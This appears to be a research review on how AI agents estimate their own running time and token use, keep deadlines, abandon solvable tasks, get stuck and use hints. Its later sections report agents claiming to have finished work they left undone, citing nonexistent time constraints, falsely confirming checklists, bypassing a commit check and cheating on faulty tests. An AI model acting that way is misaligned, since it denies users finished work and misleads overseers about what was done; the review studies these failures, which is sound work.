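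An exponent of 1 doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that always forecast double the true time would also score 1. Even a good forecaster is unlikely to score exactly 1, because a single run can be unusually fast or slow. If running times varied between repeats as much as costs did in Smékal's experiment, and tasks typically differed by a factor of 1.5, a forecaster who knew every task's usual time would score about 0.66, still far above either model's score.

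In this first experiment, an agent might have paced its work to fit a forecast it had just written, so the team collected later forecasts in separate sessions, using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models saw the task alone, the task with the program's documentation, or both plus a sandbox for trying things out. The additional information did not consistently improve the forecasts, and it led Sol to predict longer times. Sol tended to stop after about thirty minutes almost regardless of the program, so an accurate forecast depended on this habit, which Sol could not learn about from the documentation.

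The team then used a suite of 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from single exam questions to research projects. Forecasts were again too long, by a factor of about 3 for Claude Fable 5 and 7 for Sol. Among runs that scored at least 95%, the factors were 3.1 and 9.9, so failed runs that ended early don't explain the overestimates. Relative errors were largest on short tasks, while forecasts for some jobs of several hours were about right. The large multiples therefore matter less in practice than they might seem to. Forecasting five minutes for a question that takes fifteen seconds is a twentyfold error, but the difference is less than five minutes.

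The October paper, with 222 tasks, gives a more favourable picture.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median running time | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Average bias | 1.3 times too long | 1.4 times too long | 3 times too long |
| Typical miss, in either direction | 2.6 times | 2.9 times | 3.8 times |
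| Compression exponent | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

Newer models may explain some of the difference between the exponents near 1 and the flat guesses on ProgramBench, but the mixture of tasks probably matters more. On a varied suite, a model can get a high exponent just by knowing that an exam question takes less time than rebuilding a program. ProgramBench has only one kind of task, so a model has to predict which programs will take longer to rebuild. Calculating the exponent within each benchmark would show whether the newer models can do that.

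Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would remove their bias, which accounts for much of their error. Fable's and Astra's forecasts have little bias, and most of their error is scatter, which this kind of correction cannot reduce.

Garikaparthi also found overestimates, on 68 much shorter tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. He also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. They were nearly always right on random pairs, but GPT-5 was right on only two of 11 pairs he had chosen because the harder-looking task was quicker. This is good evidence that GPT-5 judges time by apparent difficulty. It is weaker evidence of how often this misleads an agent, because he chose the pairs to make that method fail and the running times in some pairs differed by less than a second.

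### Whose time is the model predicting?

These overestimates contrast with people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take, and with the agents' underestimates of their token use. Perhaps the models give the time a person would need because their training data contains much more about how long people take than about how long models take.

The August study tested this by asking Fable 5 and Sol, in 4,100 fresh sessions, how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Both models gave slightly shorter estimates for themselves than for another AI agent. Swapping "complete" for "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%, so the differences between workers are too large to be an effect of wording. For rebuilding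 LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a human, or about two years of full-time work.

The models' estimates don't simply repeat human times. Neither model predicted that AI would be faster than a person on short tasks, but the predicted advantage grew to about tenfold on long ones. Their forecasts were also least accurate on short tasks. Plausibly, the estimates account for AI's speed on long tasks but default to human times on short ones.

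This also helps explain the common complaint that coding agents overestimate how long their work will take. The blog post *coding agents sense of time* cites a developer whose chatbot feature took a single day after Claude had estimated "3-4 weeks of work". A request for a project plan usually doesn't say who will do the work, and most plans in a model's training text were for human teams, so the model may be estimating how long a human team would take. Asking "how long will this take you?" should produce a shorter estimate, though it will probably still be too long.

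### Estimates after the work

An agent that has finished a job can use the transcript to estimate how long the job took. The team asked agents how long their runs had taken, removing one source of information at a time. Agents first had their finished session, their usual tools and a tool that reported elapsed time. The team then removed the elapsed-time tool, followed by all other tools. Next, the team sent a reconstructed transcript directly to the model, outside the harness, and finally removed the timestamps from that transcript.

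With the elapsed-time tool, the agents' estimates were almost exact. In August, they got a little worse at each of the next two steps, then clearly worse outside the harness, and twice as bad as that without timestamps. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko repeated the test in October on 23 tasks, moving outside the harness made little difference, and nearly all the increase in error came from removing the time clues. Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's reached about 2.6. The agents had evidently been getting the time from their own transcripts, and many searched for it there.

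The last step removed the models' hidden reasoning as well as the timestamps. On an exam question the reasoning is most of the run, so little remained to judge from. Leaving out the exam questions, the misses without timestamps were only 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. An agent with a long transcript can therefore make a fair estimate without a clock. Once the clues were gone, Astra often gave no number at first, which seems sensible, and had to be asked again in 29 of 46 cases.

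An agent may be able to estimate running time fairly well just from the length of the transcript. The August post reports a correlation of 0.91 between transcript length and running time, so length alone accounts for about 83% of the variation. Among runs with equally long transcripts, the slower ones still tended to get somewhat longer estimates, with a partial correlation of 0.4. But that accounts for only 16% of the variation left over after length, or about 3% of the total.

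The post took this as a sign that agents track more than the number of tokens. But these agents could see their timestamps, and reading a few of them would produce the same result without any inner sense of time. The October paper specifies that 0.91 is the correlation with the number of visible events in Claude Code, and that the figure in Codex is 0.52. The agents' estimates did slightly worse than this count in both harnesses, at 0.86 and 0.48. The paper also states that these correlations don't establish whether the estimates add anything to transcript length, so the 0.4 deserves little weight. Repeating the calculation on transcripts without timestamps would be a better test.

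Agents without a clock also borrow time estimates from each other. In AI Village, a long-running project where several agents work together on computers, an agent that had just seen another's estimate gave one within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. One agent claimed to have worked for "80+ minutes" when it had worked for 74. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

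### How far the figures generalise

The August post is a preliminary forum report on a handful of models, and the October paper covers only three agents from two companies. Running times also depend on more than the model. Opus 4.8 took about five times as long as GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, although the two generate text at similar speeds. The post attributed this to harness and effort, noting that GPT models take about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. Yet when the team later ran Fable 5.1 in both harnesses with instructions about how long to work, it usually took longer in Codex, by a median factor of 1.7. The team used a different provider for the Codex runs, which may explain some of the difference.

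The models' forecasts did not change between harnesses, so changing the software around a model can turn an accurate forecast into a badly wrong one. The effort setting also affects accuracy. In Garikaparthi's experiment, GPT-5's median overestimate fell from 7.8-fold at minimal reasoning effort to 3.8-fold at high effort, which he attributes to the work taking longer, not to better self-knowledge. The size of an overestimate therefore depends on the set-up, but the finding that agents estimate their own speed poorly is much more secure.

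### Clocks and deadlines

Some harnesses now give agents a clock to help them track running time. *Time-Aware Agents* (2026) describes one that Codex added in June. A clock lets an agent tell how long a run has taken, as the after-run estimates show, but that doesn't mean the agent will use it to control its work.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by telling agents how long to work on each of the 222 tasks. They used three durations per task and gave the agents a clock tool. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested duration. Astra was on time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. Swapping harnesses for some of the tasks did not change this order, so most of the difference comes from the models.

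Fable usually did most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, and then measured elapsed time from that reading. On one chemistry question, it was supposed to work for 75 seconds but had been thinking for ten minutes when it first checked the time. It wrote that it was checking to pace itself, and it answered about five minutes later.

These results measure whether an agent works for a set period, not whether it meets a deadline, for which finishing early is fine. The paper's records for the harness comparison allow a rough recount of how many runs met the deadline. In their usual harnesses, 54 of Fable's 98 runs finished early or roughly on time, compared with 60 of Astra's, so the two are close. All of Astra's runs ended after the requested time, mostly by a few percent. That is reasonable for an agent told to work for twenty minutes, but an agent that did this would miss a strict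 twenty-minute deadline every time. Fable's running time hardly depended on the request, so it met long deadlines and overran short ones, sometimes tenfold.

An agent can also run for the requested time without working throughout. Of 49 on-time runs on agent tasks, Astra continued productive work to the end in 11, rechecked earlier work in 24, and appeared to finish and then explicitly slept until the time was up in 14. Sleeping technically follows the instruction, but most users would rather be told that the job was done. Increasing the requested time from the shortest to the longest, typically by a factor of 16, improved the score on only about a quarter of the tasks.

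An agent that misses the deadline in a negotiation loses the deal. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.1 had four to six minutes to negotiate a job contract. Each message used up time at a rate of 150 words a minute, and the agents knew this. They reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message also showed the time remaining. When the limit was a number of turns instead, they almost always reached a deal, even with only five turns. Five messages of their usual length would take about three minutes, so the agents under a time limit had enough time but failed to use it.

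The countdown helped considerably, but two thirds of the negotiations still ended without a deal. Across several models, Sehgal and colleagues found that conveying urgency in words could work better than giving a number of seconds. Telling models to keep track of time themselves helped some and hurt others. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) tested how well models' tool use matched people's sense of how much time had passed, for example in deciding whether information was too old to rely on. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on the paper's measure of agreement. Prompting helped most models only a little, and training on the task worked better.

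Reasoning mode makes deadlines harder to keep. On *GAIA2*, a benchmark in which events continue while the agent works, models that reason at length do well without a deadline. *Late but Valuable* (2026), a review of this research, notes that higher effort lowered scores on the benchmark's time-sensitive tasks.

A clock is little help in forecasting how long a new job will take. Garikaparthi recommends looking up how long similar jobs took before, and having the harness enforce time limits instead of relying on the model to regulate itself. The harness could also show the time remaining at every step, as in the negotiations, so that an agent would not start counting late. This would not have stopped Fable from thinking for ten minutes about a 75-second question, because the model receives a new clock reading only between steps, so the harness would have had to interrupt it.

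## Giving up on problems that could be solved

Some models stop working on a task when they could have continued. In 2025, the company Cognition noticed this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 while rebuilding its coding agent, Devin. Fortune (2025) reported that the model sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was near the end of its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Cognition called this "context anxiety". Researchers measure what a model writes and when it stops, not whether it feels anxious.

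*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) was the first systematic study of models wrongly predicting that a task will exceed their token limit. Stopping is a mistake only if the answer would have fitted and the model could have worked it out. The study gives stronger evidence for the first condition than for the second.

### The Tower of Hanoi test

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player first has to move all the disks above it out of the way, then move them back on top afterwards. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for 3 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 4,095 for 12. The method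 is the same for any number of disks, so the puzzle is a good way to test whether a model gives up on a task just because it is long.

Six models had to write out every move on a separate line. The paper reports 270 puzzles, 30 for each size from 2 to 12 disks except 9 and 11. The researchers skipped those two sizes to save resources, according to an appendix. The 30 puzzles of each size are the same puzzle with different names for the pegs and, it seems, different starting and finishing pegs.

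Another language model, the judge, then read each model's reasoning and looked for statements that the final answer would be too long to write out, such as "I cannot print all the moves". Igbinedion and colleagues classed a failure as abandonment if the judge found such a statement, and as a lack of ability if it did not.

| Model | Failures classed as abandonment | Output limit (tokens) | Solved, 8 disks | Solved, 10 disks | Solved, 12 disks |
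|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | 41% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | 29% | 5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 128,000 | 61% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 64,000 | 55% | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 65,536 | 22% | 3% | 0% |

The three lowest figures, for o4-mini, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini, may not show any abandonment. When three people labelled 50 samples of reasoning, a panel of judge models flagged 21% of the samples in which the people had found no complaint. A panel with that false-positive rate could produce figures this low even if the models never complained, but it could not produce the figures of 66% and 73%.

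The judge also looked for complaints, which don't always mean that a model gave up. A model may complain about the length, write out the moves anyway and get one wrong. Among wrong answers, those with complaints used more tokens than those without, which would be unexpected if the models had given up at the start. This could be because complaints were more common on the longer puzzles.

### Were the puzzles solvable?

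By the paper's estimate, each move takes about 13 tokens to write, or about 25 for Claude models, which split text differently. A 10-disk solution therefore takes about 13,000 tokens, or 26,000 for Claude, and fits easily. A 12-disk solution takes about 53,000, which leaves DeepSeek R1 and Kimi under 7,000 tokens for any reasoning they do first. For the Claude models, the same solution takes about 102,000 tokens, far more than their limit of 64,000. A Claude model that says the 12-disk answer won't fit is therefore correct, but the study counts it as anxious.

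This inflates the highest figure in the table. The 12-disk puzzles make up about 35% of Sonnet 3.7's failures. If its output contained complaints about all of them, excluding them would lower the share of its failures counted as abandonment from 73% to about 59%.

Some of the paper's numbers can't be right, though. It reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles, which should have been impossible if the answer took 102,000 tokens. Perhaps Claude uses fewer tokens per move than estimated, since the answer would fit if each move took under 16. But 2% of 30 puzzles is less than one puzzle, so the success rates are best treated as approximate.

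Even when the answer fits, a model may be unable to produce it, because one wrong move ruins the solution. Sonnet 4.5 seldom complained and solved 55% of the 8-disk puzzles. If it was equally likely to make a mistake on every move, it got about 99.8% of moves right. At that rate it would solve 9% of the 10-disk puzzles, but it solved 16%. So most attempts at 10 disks would probably fail even if no model gave up. One could test this by telling a model that has given up to write out the moves anyway and measuring how often it succeeds.

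### Does overestimating the length make models give up?

Igbinedion and colleagues think models give up because they overestimate how many tokens the solution needs. On average, the models' estimates were 24% too high in attempts with a complaint and 19% too low in the others. Coding agents also underestimate their token use.

These estimates are weak evidence for that explanation because the researchers collected them after each attempt, by showing the model its finished answer and asking how many tokens it contained, not counting the reasoning. A model that had stopped after 20 moves was estimating the length of those 20 moves, not of the full solution. Giving up could easily have caused the overestimate, rather than the reverse. When agents forecast running times, they tended to guess too high for short jobs and did better on long ones. If models also guess too high for short texts and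 too low for long ones, they will overestimate abandoned answers and underestimate complete ones, whether or not they were worried.

An error of 24%, even in a forecast, would also be too small to explain most of the cases where models gave up. A Claude model that overestimated the 10-disk solution by 24% would expect it to take about 32,000 tokens, half its limit. Only the 12-disk puzzles are close enough to the other models' limits for such an error to matter. A model that gave up on a shorter puzzle probably either assumed a much lower limit, since the prompt didn't mention one, or tends to avoid writing a thousand nearly identical lines. Asking for the estimate before the attempt and telling the models different limits would distinguish these explanations.

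The effects of complaining are also hard to establish. When the researchers compared runs by the same model on puzzles of the same size, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower in runs with a complaint. Some of that gap must be a real effect, because a model that doesn't write out the answer can't be right. But a model that has lost its place in the puzzle might be more likely both to complain and to make a mistake, and the comparison can't rule that out.

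Correct answers with a complaint used about 2,300 (54%) more tokens than those without. The paper takes this as a sign that worrying makes models less efficient. But longer reasoning also gives a complaint more chances to appear, so the causation may run the other way. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, accuracy was again lower in runs with a complaint, but correct answers with a complaint were shorter than those without. The appendix nevertheless describes the two sets of results as similar.

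### Training a model not to give up

The training experiment better tests how much giving up matters. Igbinedion and colleagues took GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model, and trained it on reasoning that had led to correct solutions and contained no complaints. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks, then tested it on puzzles with odd numbers and on grids it had not trained on. They trained a second copy on the same amount of correct reasoning with the complaints left in. The table gives the number of puzzles solved out of 30.

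| Test | Complaint rate, before and after | Solved before training | Solved after training without complaints | Solved after training with complaints left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 5%, 2% | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| 5 disks | 28%, 12% | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| 7 disks | 63%, 34% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 × 5 grid | not given | 1 | 9 | 7 |

At 7 disks, the training cut the complaint rate nearly in half, but the model solved only one more puzzle, so it must have still failed in most of the runs where it no longer complained. This suggests that this model, at least, complained mostly because it couldn't solve the puzzle. The retrained model also wrote up to 38,000 tokens on puzzles it persisted with and still got wrong.

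The gap between the two trained copies at 5 disks, 25 against 14, is unlikely to be due to chance. Reasoning that contains complaints seems to be bad training material, perhaps because it teaches the model to stop or because it is more muddled in other ways. On the grids, most of the improvement came from training on correct reasoning of either kind.

### Stopping early in long runs

All six models in the Hanoi test date from 2025, and each was writing out a single answer. Reports from people who run agents for hours are less systematic, but they cover newer models and more useful work.

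Cognition's workaround for Sonnet 4.5 is the closest thing to a causal test. According to Fortune, Cognition found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. The engineers switched on a version with a million-token window but capped its use at 200,000. The model then seemed to act as if it had plenty of room, and it stopped taking shortcuts. Unlike the Hanoi study, the workaround changed the model's estimate of its limit while keeping its actual use within the old one. This is still one company's account of one model, without a controlled comparison.

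Sonnet 4.5's responses rarely included complaints about the Hanoi puzzles, so its problem was probably with a context window that was filling up rather than with long answers. Anthropic found much the same in its own harness. Sonnet 4.5 still wrapped up early when the harness summarised the earlier conversation, so the engineers had to clear the window and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Anthropic also advised developers whose harness summarises old text to tell the model about this and instruct it not to stop early because of its token budget.

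In the same engineering post, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed that behavior", and the team dropped the resets. However, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Opus 4.5 regularly left parts of large, loosely specified tasks undone and then claimed to have finished, usually near the end of its context window. Opus 4.6 did this less, but tended to do it at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, well before its million-token context window was full.

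Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the tasks. Anthropic's agents were building apps, with a separate agent to test the result and send it back. The Redwood author was often running research projects whose results are hard to check, and noticed that the models tended to skip the parts where they were most likely to fail. These are one person's impressions, without failure rates, but they are detailed. For example, when a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, Opus 4.5 sometimes cited time constraints that did not exist. Setting a budget gave it another excuse to stop, so the author recommends setting budgets higher than one would like.

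When asked directly whether it had completed the instructions, the model typically said at once that it hadn't. This suggests a failure of control, in which the agent could tell that work was missing but stopped anyway, although the question may have prompted it to check for the first time. The author guesses that training rewarded early finishes, either because length was penalized or because runs that overflowed the context window scored nothing. A model trained that way could stop early without having misjudged the task or its own ability.

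Making the agent continue was surprisingly difficult. The harness was set up to keep a run going until the agent said it had gone through a checklist, but the agent sometimes said so when it hadn't. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the model spent so long on it. Using smaller tasks and having a fresh agent pick up what the last one had missed worked better.

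### When partial work earns credit

An August 2026 experiment tested whether an agent's willingness to start depends on what it stands to gain. The researchers asked Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a model without a reasoning mode, to add an automatic check to a small Python project. This check had to block any commit (a saved set of changes) while the code contained type errors, such as passing text to a function that expects a number. The agent then had to commit its own work, fixing any errors that came up. The researchers planted 10, 51 or 258 errors and ran the agent 100 times for each number of errors.

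| Errors in the project | Quit without committing | Quit without editing any code | Committed honestly | Committed by a workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 15 | 25 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 0 | 33 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 0 | 22 |

With 10 errors, the agents that quit nearly always tried to fix something first, and they typically took 56 steps before giving up. With 258 errors, nearly all the agents that quit did so without editing the code, typically after 17 steps. They had the full list of errors but never worked out how long the repairs would take. The researchers describe this as a reflex set off by a large number.

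They then added a short note about grading to the 258-error task. When the note said that only a clean commit would count, 1 run in 100 began repairs and confirmed progress with the type checker. When it said that each fixed error would earn partial credit, 41 in 100 did. The agent's ability and the number of errors were the same in both cases, so a belief that it couldn't fix the errors is not enough to explain why it had been quitting.

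None of the 41 finished, and none could have, because the harness allowed only 100 steps and the repairs needed more. The 258-error task therefore doesn't show an agent abandoning something it could have completed. An agent that expects to fall short has good reason to begin only if partial repairs count. Quitting was thus a sensible response to the grading, although the agent quit so early that it can hardly have assessed how much work was involved.

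The note may also have changed what the agent thought the task was. In some of the runs that quit, the agent ended by reporting that the check was working, since it had blocked the commit as intended. One agent wrote that the existing errors "are not part of the requirements", although the instructions said to fix them. A formula that counts fixed errors makes clear that the task is to fix errors. The researchers could have separated this from the effect of the credit by stressing the repairs without mentioning grades.

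The experiment used one small model, but the difference between partial and total failure seems to affect a stronger one as well. In *Why do models task game?*, the source of the experiment's task, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to write a program that would be graded by several tests, one of them faulty. It cheated more often when failing one test lost it all credit than when it could keep credit for the others. In Qwen's case, the grading note affected whether it tried, but it used workarounds equally often under both notes, in 12 runs out of 100.

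### Stopping because the work looks finished

An agent can also stop too soon without recognizing that it is giving up. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on updating the user documentation of open-source software. The agents used models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8 Max. Each agent received a project and either a code change or a report of a gap in the documentation, and had to write the update or decide that none was needed. The best agent scored 47 out of 100. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds documentation agents.

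The team examined 1,267 updates and the records of how the agents produced them, then assigned causes to the faults. An update could have several causes. The most common, at 36%, was describing a feature without checking how people use it. In 33% of cases, the agent had not looked at the decisive evidence and had filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30%, it had found one reasonable page to edit but had not looked for others that the change affected.

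In an update about Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of computers, the agent wrote that version 4 uses a new method by default for both installing and upgrading. But software installed with version 3 keeps the old method when it is upgraded, unless the user switches. The agent opened with the wrong rule even though it explained this exception correctly further down. In other cases, agents searched for existing documentation of a feature, found none, and concluded that the project had left the feature undocumented on purpose, when they were supposed to write the missing documentation.

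Liu and colleagues call this "premature closure" and argue that the agents lack a reliable rule for when they know enough to start writing. The agents had no internet connection, but this was rarely the problem. They tried to fetch outside information they needed in only 10 of 683 runs on tasks where every agent did badly. These causes are inferred from records of the runs, and nobody tested whether the updates improved when the agents had to search for longer.

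The agents also did not work harder on harder tasks. For each agent, the team measured a task's difficulty by how badly the other six had done on it. The rank correlation between difficulty and the agent's own effort was only 0.034 when effort was measured in tokens and 0.030 when it was measured in tool calls. Runs that stopped investigating early were not noticeably shorter either. An agent can settle on the wrong page in a few steps and then spend a long time polishing it.

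The near-zero correlation is less alarming if the agents could not tell which tasks were hard, which may have been the case here. A task on which the other six agents failed may look easy but have a catch, such as a second page that also needs changing, and an agent that misses the catch has no reason to spend longer. Running each agent only once per task also adds noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Coding agents generally use more tokens on the bugs they fail to fix, but they can run a test and see it fail. The documentation in these projects had no equivalent test to show that a page was wrong.

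## Getting stuck: repeated approaches, hints and feedback

A failed test often doesn't show a coding agent what went wrong. The agent's approach may be poor, or the bug may be one it can't fix. The best next step depends on which is more likely.

Suppose the agent starts with an even chance that it can fix a bug at all, and each attempt at a fixable bug works 40% of the time. After n failures, Bayes' rule gives

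chance that the bug is fixable = 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.6ⁿ + 0.5)

The chance that the next attempt works is 0.4 times that.

| Failures so far | Chance that the bug is fixable | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

If an attempt costs $1 and a fix is worth $10, an attempt is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 10%. The agent should therefore try up to three times and then stop.

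These figures assume that each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success. An agent that makes the same failed edit four times has spent the money for four attempts but tested only one edit, so it still knows little about whether a different one would work.

### When to go back to an old approach

After a failure, it is sometimes better to return to an approach that has already failed than to try a new one. The economist Wu (2026) worked out when this is true in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*. In his model, a solver can work on the approaches it already has or spend resources on finding a new one. A flawed approach never succeeds, while a sound one eventually does, and usually sooner if the problem is easy.

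A solver that knows how hard a problem is should never return to an approach it has abandoned. If it doesn't know, and approach B fails after approach A did, the second failure is a sign that the problem is hard. Even a sound approach often fails on a hard problem, so the failure of A is now weaker evidence against A, and returning to it can make sense.

In an invented example, half of all approaches are sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. One try at a sound approach works 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% if it is hard. After approach A fails once, the chance that it is sound is 31%. If approach B also fails once, the chance that A is sound rises to 35%, even though the solver has not tried A again.

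Meanwhile, new approaches become less attractive. After A fails, a new approach is 15 percentage points more likely to work than another try at A. After B fails, that advantage falls to 11 points. If thinking of a new approach is worth the effort only when the advantage is at least 12 points, a solver looking one try ahead should look for B but not for a third approach. It should go back to A or B, and if that fails, switch to the other. In Wu's full solution, the solver likewise alternates between new and old approaches, and works longer on the ones it has before looking for each new one.

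This is a theory of ideal problem-solving, not a test of language models. It also assumes the problem is worth working on, so it doesn't cover when to quit. But it does imply that returning to an old approach is not, by itself, evidence that an agent is stuck.

### Repeating what has failed

The Decoder's *Language models can overthink and get stuck in endless thought loops* describes a 2025 study by Cuadron and colleagues, who scored about 4,000 coding runs for "overthinking". Some agents kept planning without acting, some took several actions at once without waiting for results, and some quit because they imagined that a fix would fail. Models that overthought more solved fewer problems, but smaller models also overthought more, so general ability may explain part of that pattern.

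A more recent paper, *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026), gives some idea of how common loops are. Dong and Shigida ran agents on 216 competitive-programming problems and had GPT-4.1 classify what went wrong. Repeated small changes to a wrong approach accounted for 7.4%, while slow or inefficient algorithms accounted for 19.3%. The published categories add up to only about 41%, and it is unclear what the percentages are shares of. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that loops were a minor cause of failure.

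Dong and Shigida also compared one long agent run with many answers generated independently by the same model. With up to $2 per problem, the independent answers solved more problems for the same money. They also outperformed three shorter agent runs that split the budget. This may be partly because a model that starts afresh can't get stuck on its last attempt. However, a problem counted as solved if the judge accepted any of the independent answers, so this method got many submissions per problem, while each agent run seems to have got only one.

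To choose between methods, they recommend the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and c is its cost. An attempt that costs 10 cents and works 10% of the time scores 1.05, and an agent run that costs $1 and works half the time scores 0.69. Ten of the cheap attempts also cost $1, and at least one of them succeeds 65% of the time.

The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, which is wrong if the problem may be beyond the model. In the bug example, the first attempt has a 20% chance of working. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would work 49% of the time. The real figure is 39%, because half the time the agent can't fix the bug however often it tries.

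The most detailed study of fixation is Yang, Liu and Sun's *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026). They built ToolPulse, a program that watches a coding agent's tool calls and sends it a message when it detects a problem. They tested it with three models on 90 bugs, running each model on each bug once without ToolPulse and once with each of four kinds of message.

One problem it looks for is "strategic fixation", in which three successive stretches of work look nearly the same. It gave 1,841 warnings of this in 1,080 runs. Another language model judged 1,134 of them justified and the rest, more than a third, false alarms or unclear. The agent carried on as before after 417 (37%) of the justified warnings.

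That figure is a rough measure of stubbornness. The judge saw at most three steps after each warning, and an agent may need more to change course. The main experiment also has no comparable figure for agents that got no warning, so some of the warned agents that changed course might have done so anyway.

A smaller pilot with two of the models did make that comparison. The same loop recurred later in the run after 34 of 55 loops without messages and 20 of 45 with them. The messages may have helped, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

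The shortest message, which only described the problem, worked best. Among justified warnings about fixation, agents made a real correction after 70% of these short messages, compared with 59% when the message also included standard advice and 60% when another model wrote advice for the situation.

A warning can also interrupt an agent that is doing the right thing. In one pilot run, the tests failed because the testing program pytest was missing. The agent that received no warning messages later installed it, while the agent that received them first tried to write a substitute and installed pytest only after several more failures.

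The warnings hardly affected how many bugs the agents fixed. Without them, the agents fixed 101 bugs in 270 runs, and with the various messages they fixed between 99 and 105. Either the agents repeated themselves because the bugs were hard, which may also explain repeated file edits in runs that use a lot of resources, or they switched from one wrong approach to another.

### Hints in the instructions

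An agent warned that it is stuck still has to work out what to do instead. More useful help can come from a hint in its instructions, a hint it asks for, a reviewer's criticism, or evidence it finds on its own.

An agent can fail to benefit from help either by ignoring it or by following it and still not solving the problem. Suppose someone tells a coding agent that the fault is in the code that reads dates. The agent might never open that code, or it might open it and still not find the fault. Either way the patch fails, so the success rate alone doesn't show which happened.

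*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) describes a clear case of an agent using a hint. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol managed two human workers in Cairo over chat. It had 7,000 Egyptian pounds and five shifts to build as many USB desk lamps as it could, and it built two. Early on, it bought only one of the five phone stands that a shop had in stock, and later it had powered lights but nothing to mount them on.

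Ahmed and Khalil then turned the first two shifts into a simulation in which another copy of the model played the workers, the shops and the city. GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp without a hint and 9.2 with a one-page note from a "previous project manager". The note covered where to buy parts, who could wire them, the scarcity of stands and earlier managers' mistakes.

Each average comes from only five runs, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The note mixed facts about the city with advice on how to manage the work, so the comparison can't show which helped more. The agent could have learned many of the facts by sending the workers to look, but agents without the note tended to stop searching. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped looking for stands or lights in 11 of its 15 runs while more were still available.

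The note helped Claude Opus 5.5 less, raising its average from 2.2 to 4.6 lamps. Ahmed and Khalil had revised the note to address GPT-6.1 Sol's mistakes, so the smaller gain doesn't show that Claude Opus 5.5 was less likely to follow advice.

These two models also use hints in written puzzles. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) contains puzzles that were sometimes posted with hints. Removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate from 55% to 45% on 38 puzzles, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 50% to 35% on 40. The overall loss was only four puzzles for GPT-6.1 Sol and six for Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly all of it came from puzzles with at least two hints, as one would expect if the models were using the hints.

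A hint can also be wrong, so an agent that can't check it has good reason to trust it only partly. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a correct hint raised a Qwen3.5 search agent's accuracy from 29% to 46% and a Nemotron agent's from 13% to 34%, but both still got most questions wrong. With a wrong hint, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell only to 26%, and Nemotron's rose to 19%.

The best-known negative result comes from *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight models cases to decide, such as whether to refund a customer or reverse an edit to a Wikipedia article. The facts on the opening page often pointed to the wrong decision, and the agent had to visit other pages to find the truth. The hints suggested where to look, such as in a user's actual comments.

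| Type of case | Change in share of required pages visited | Change in decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping disputes | +16.0 points | +11.4 points |
| Reddit moderation | +9.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Wikipedia edits | +3.2 points | 0 |

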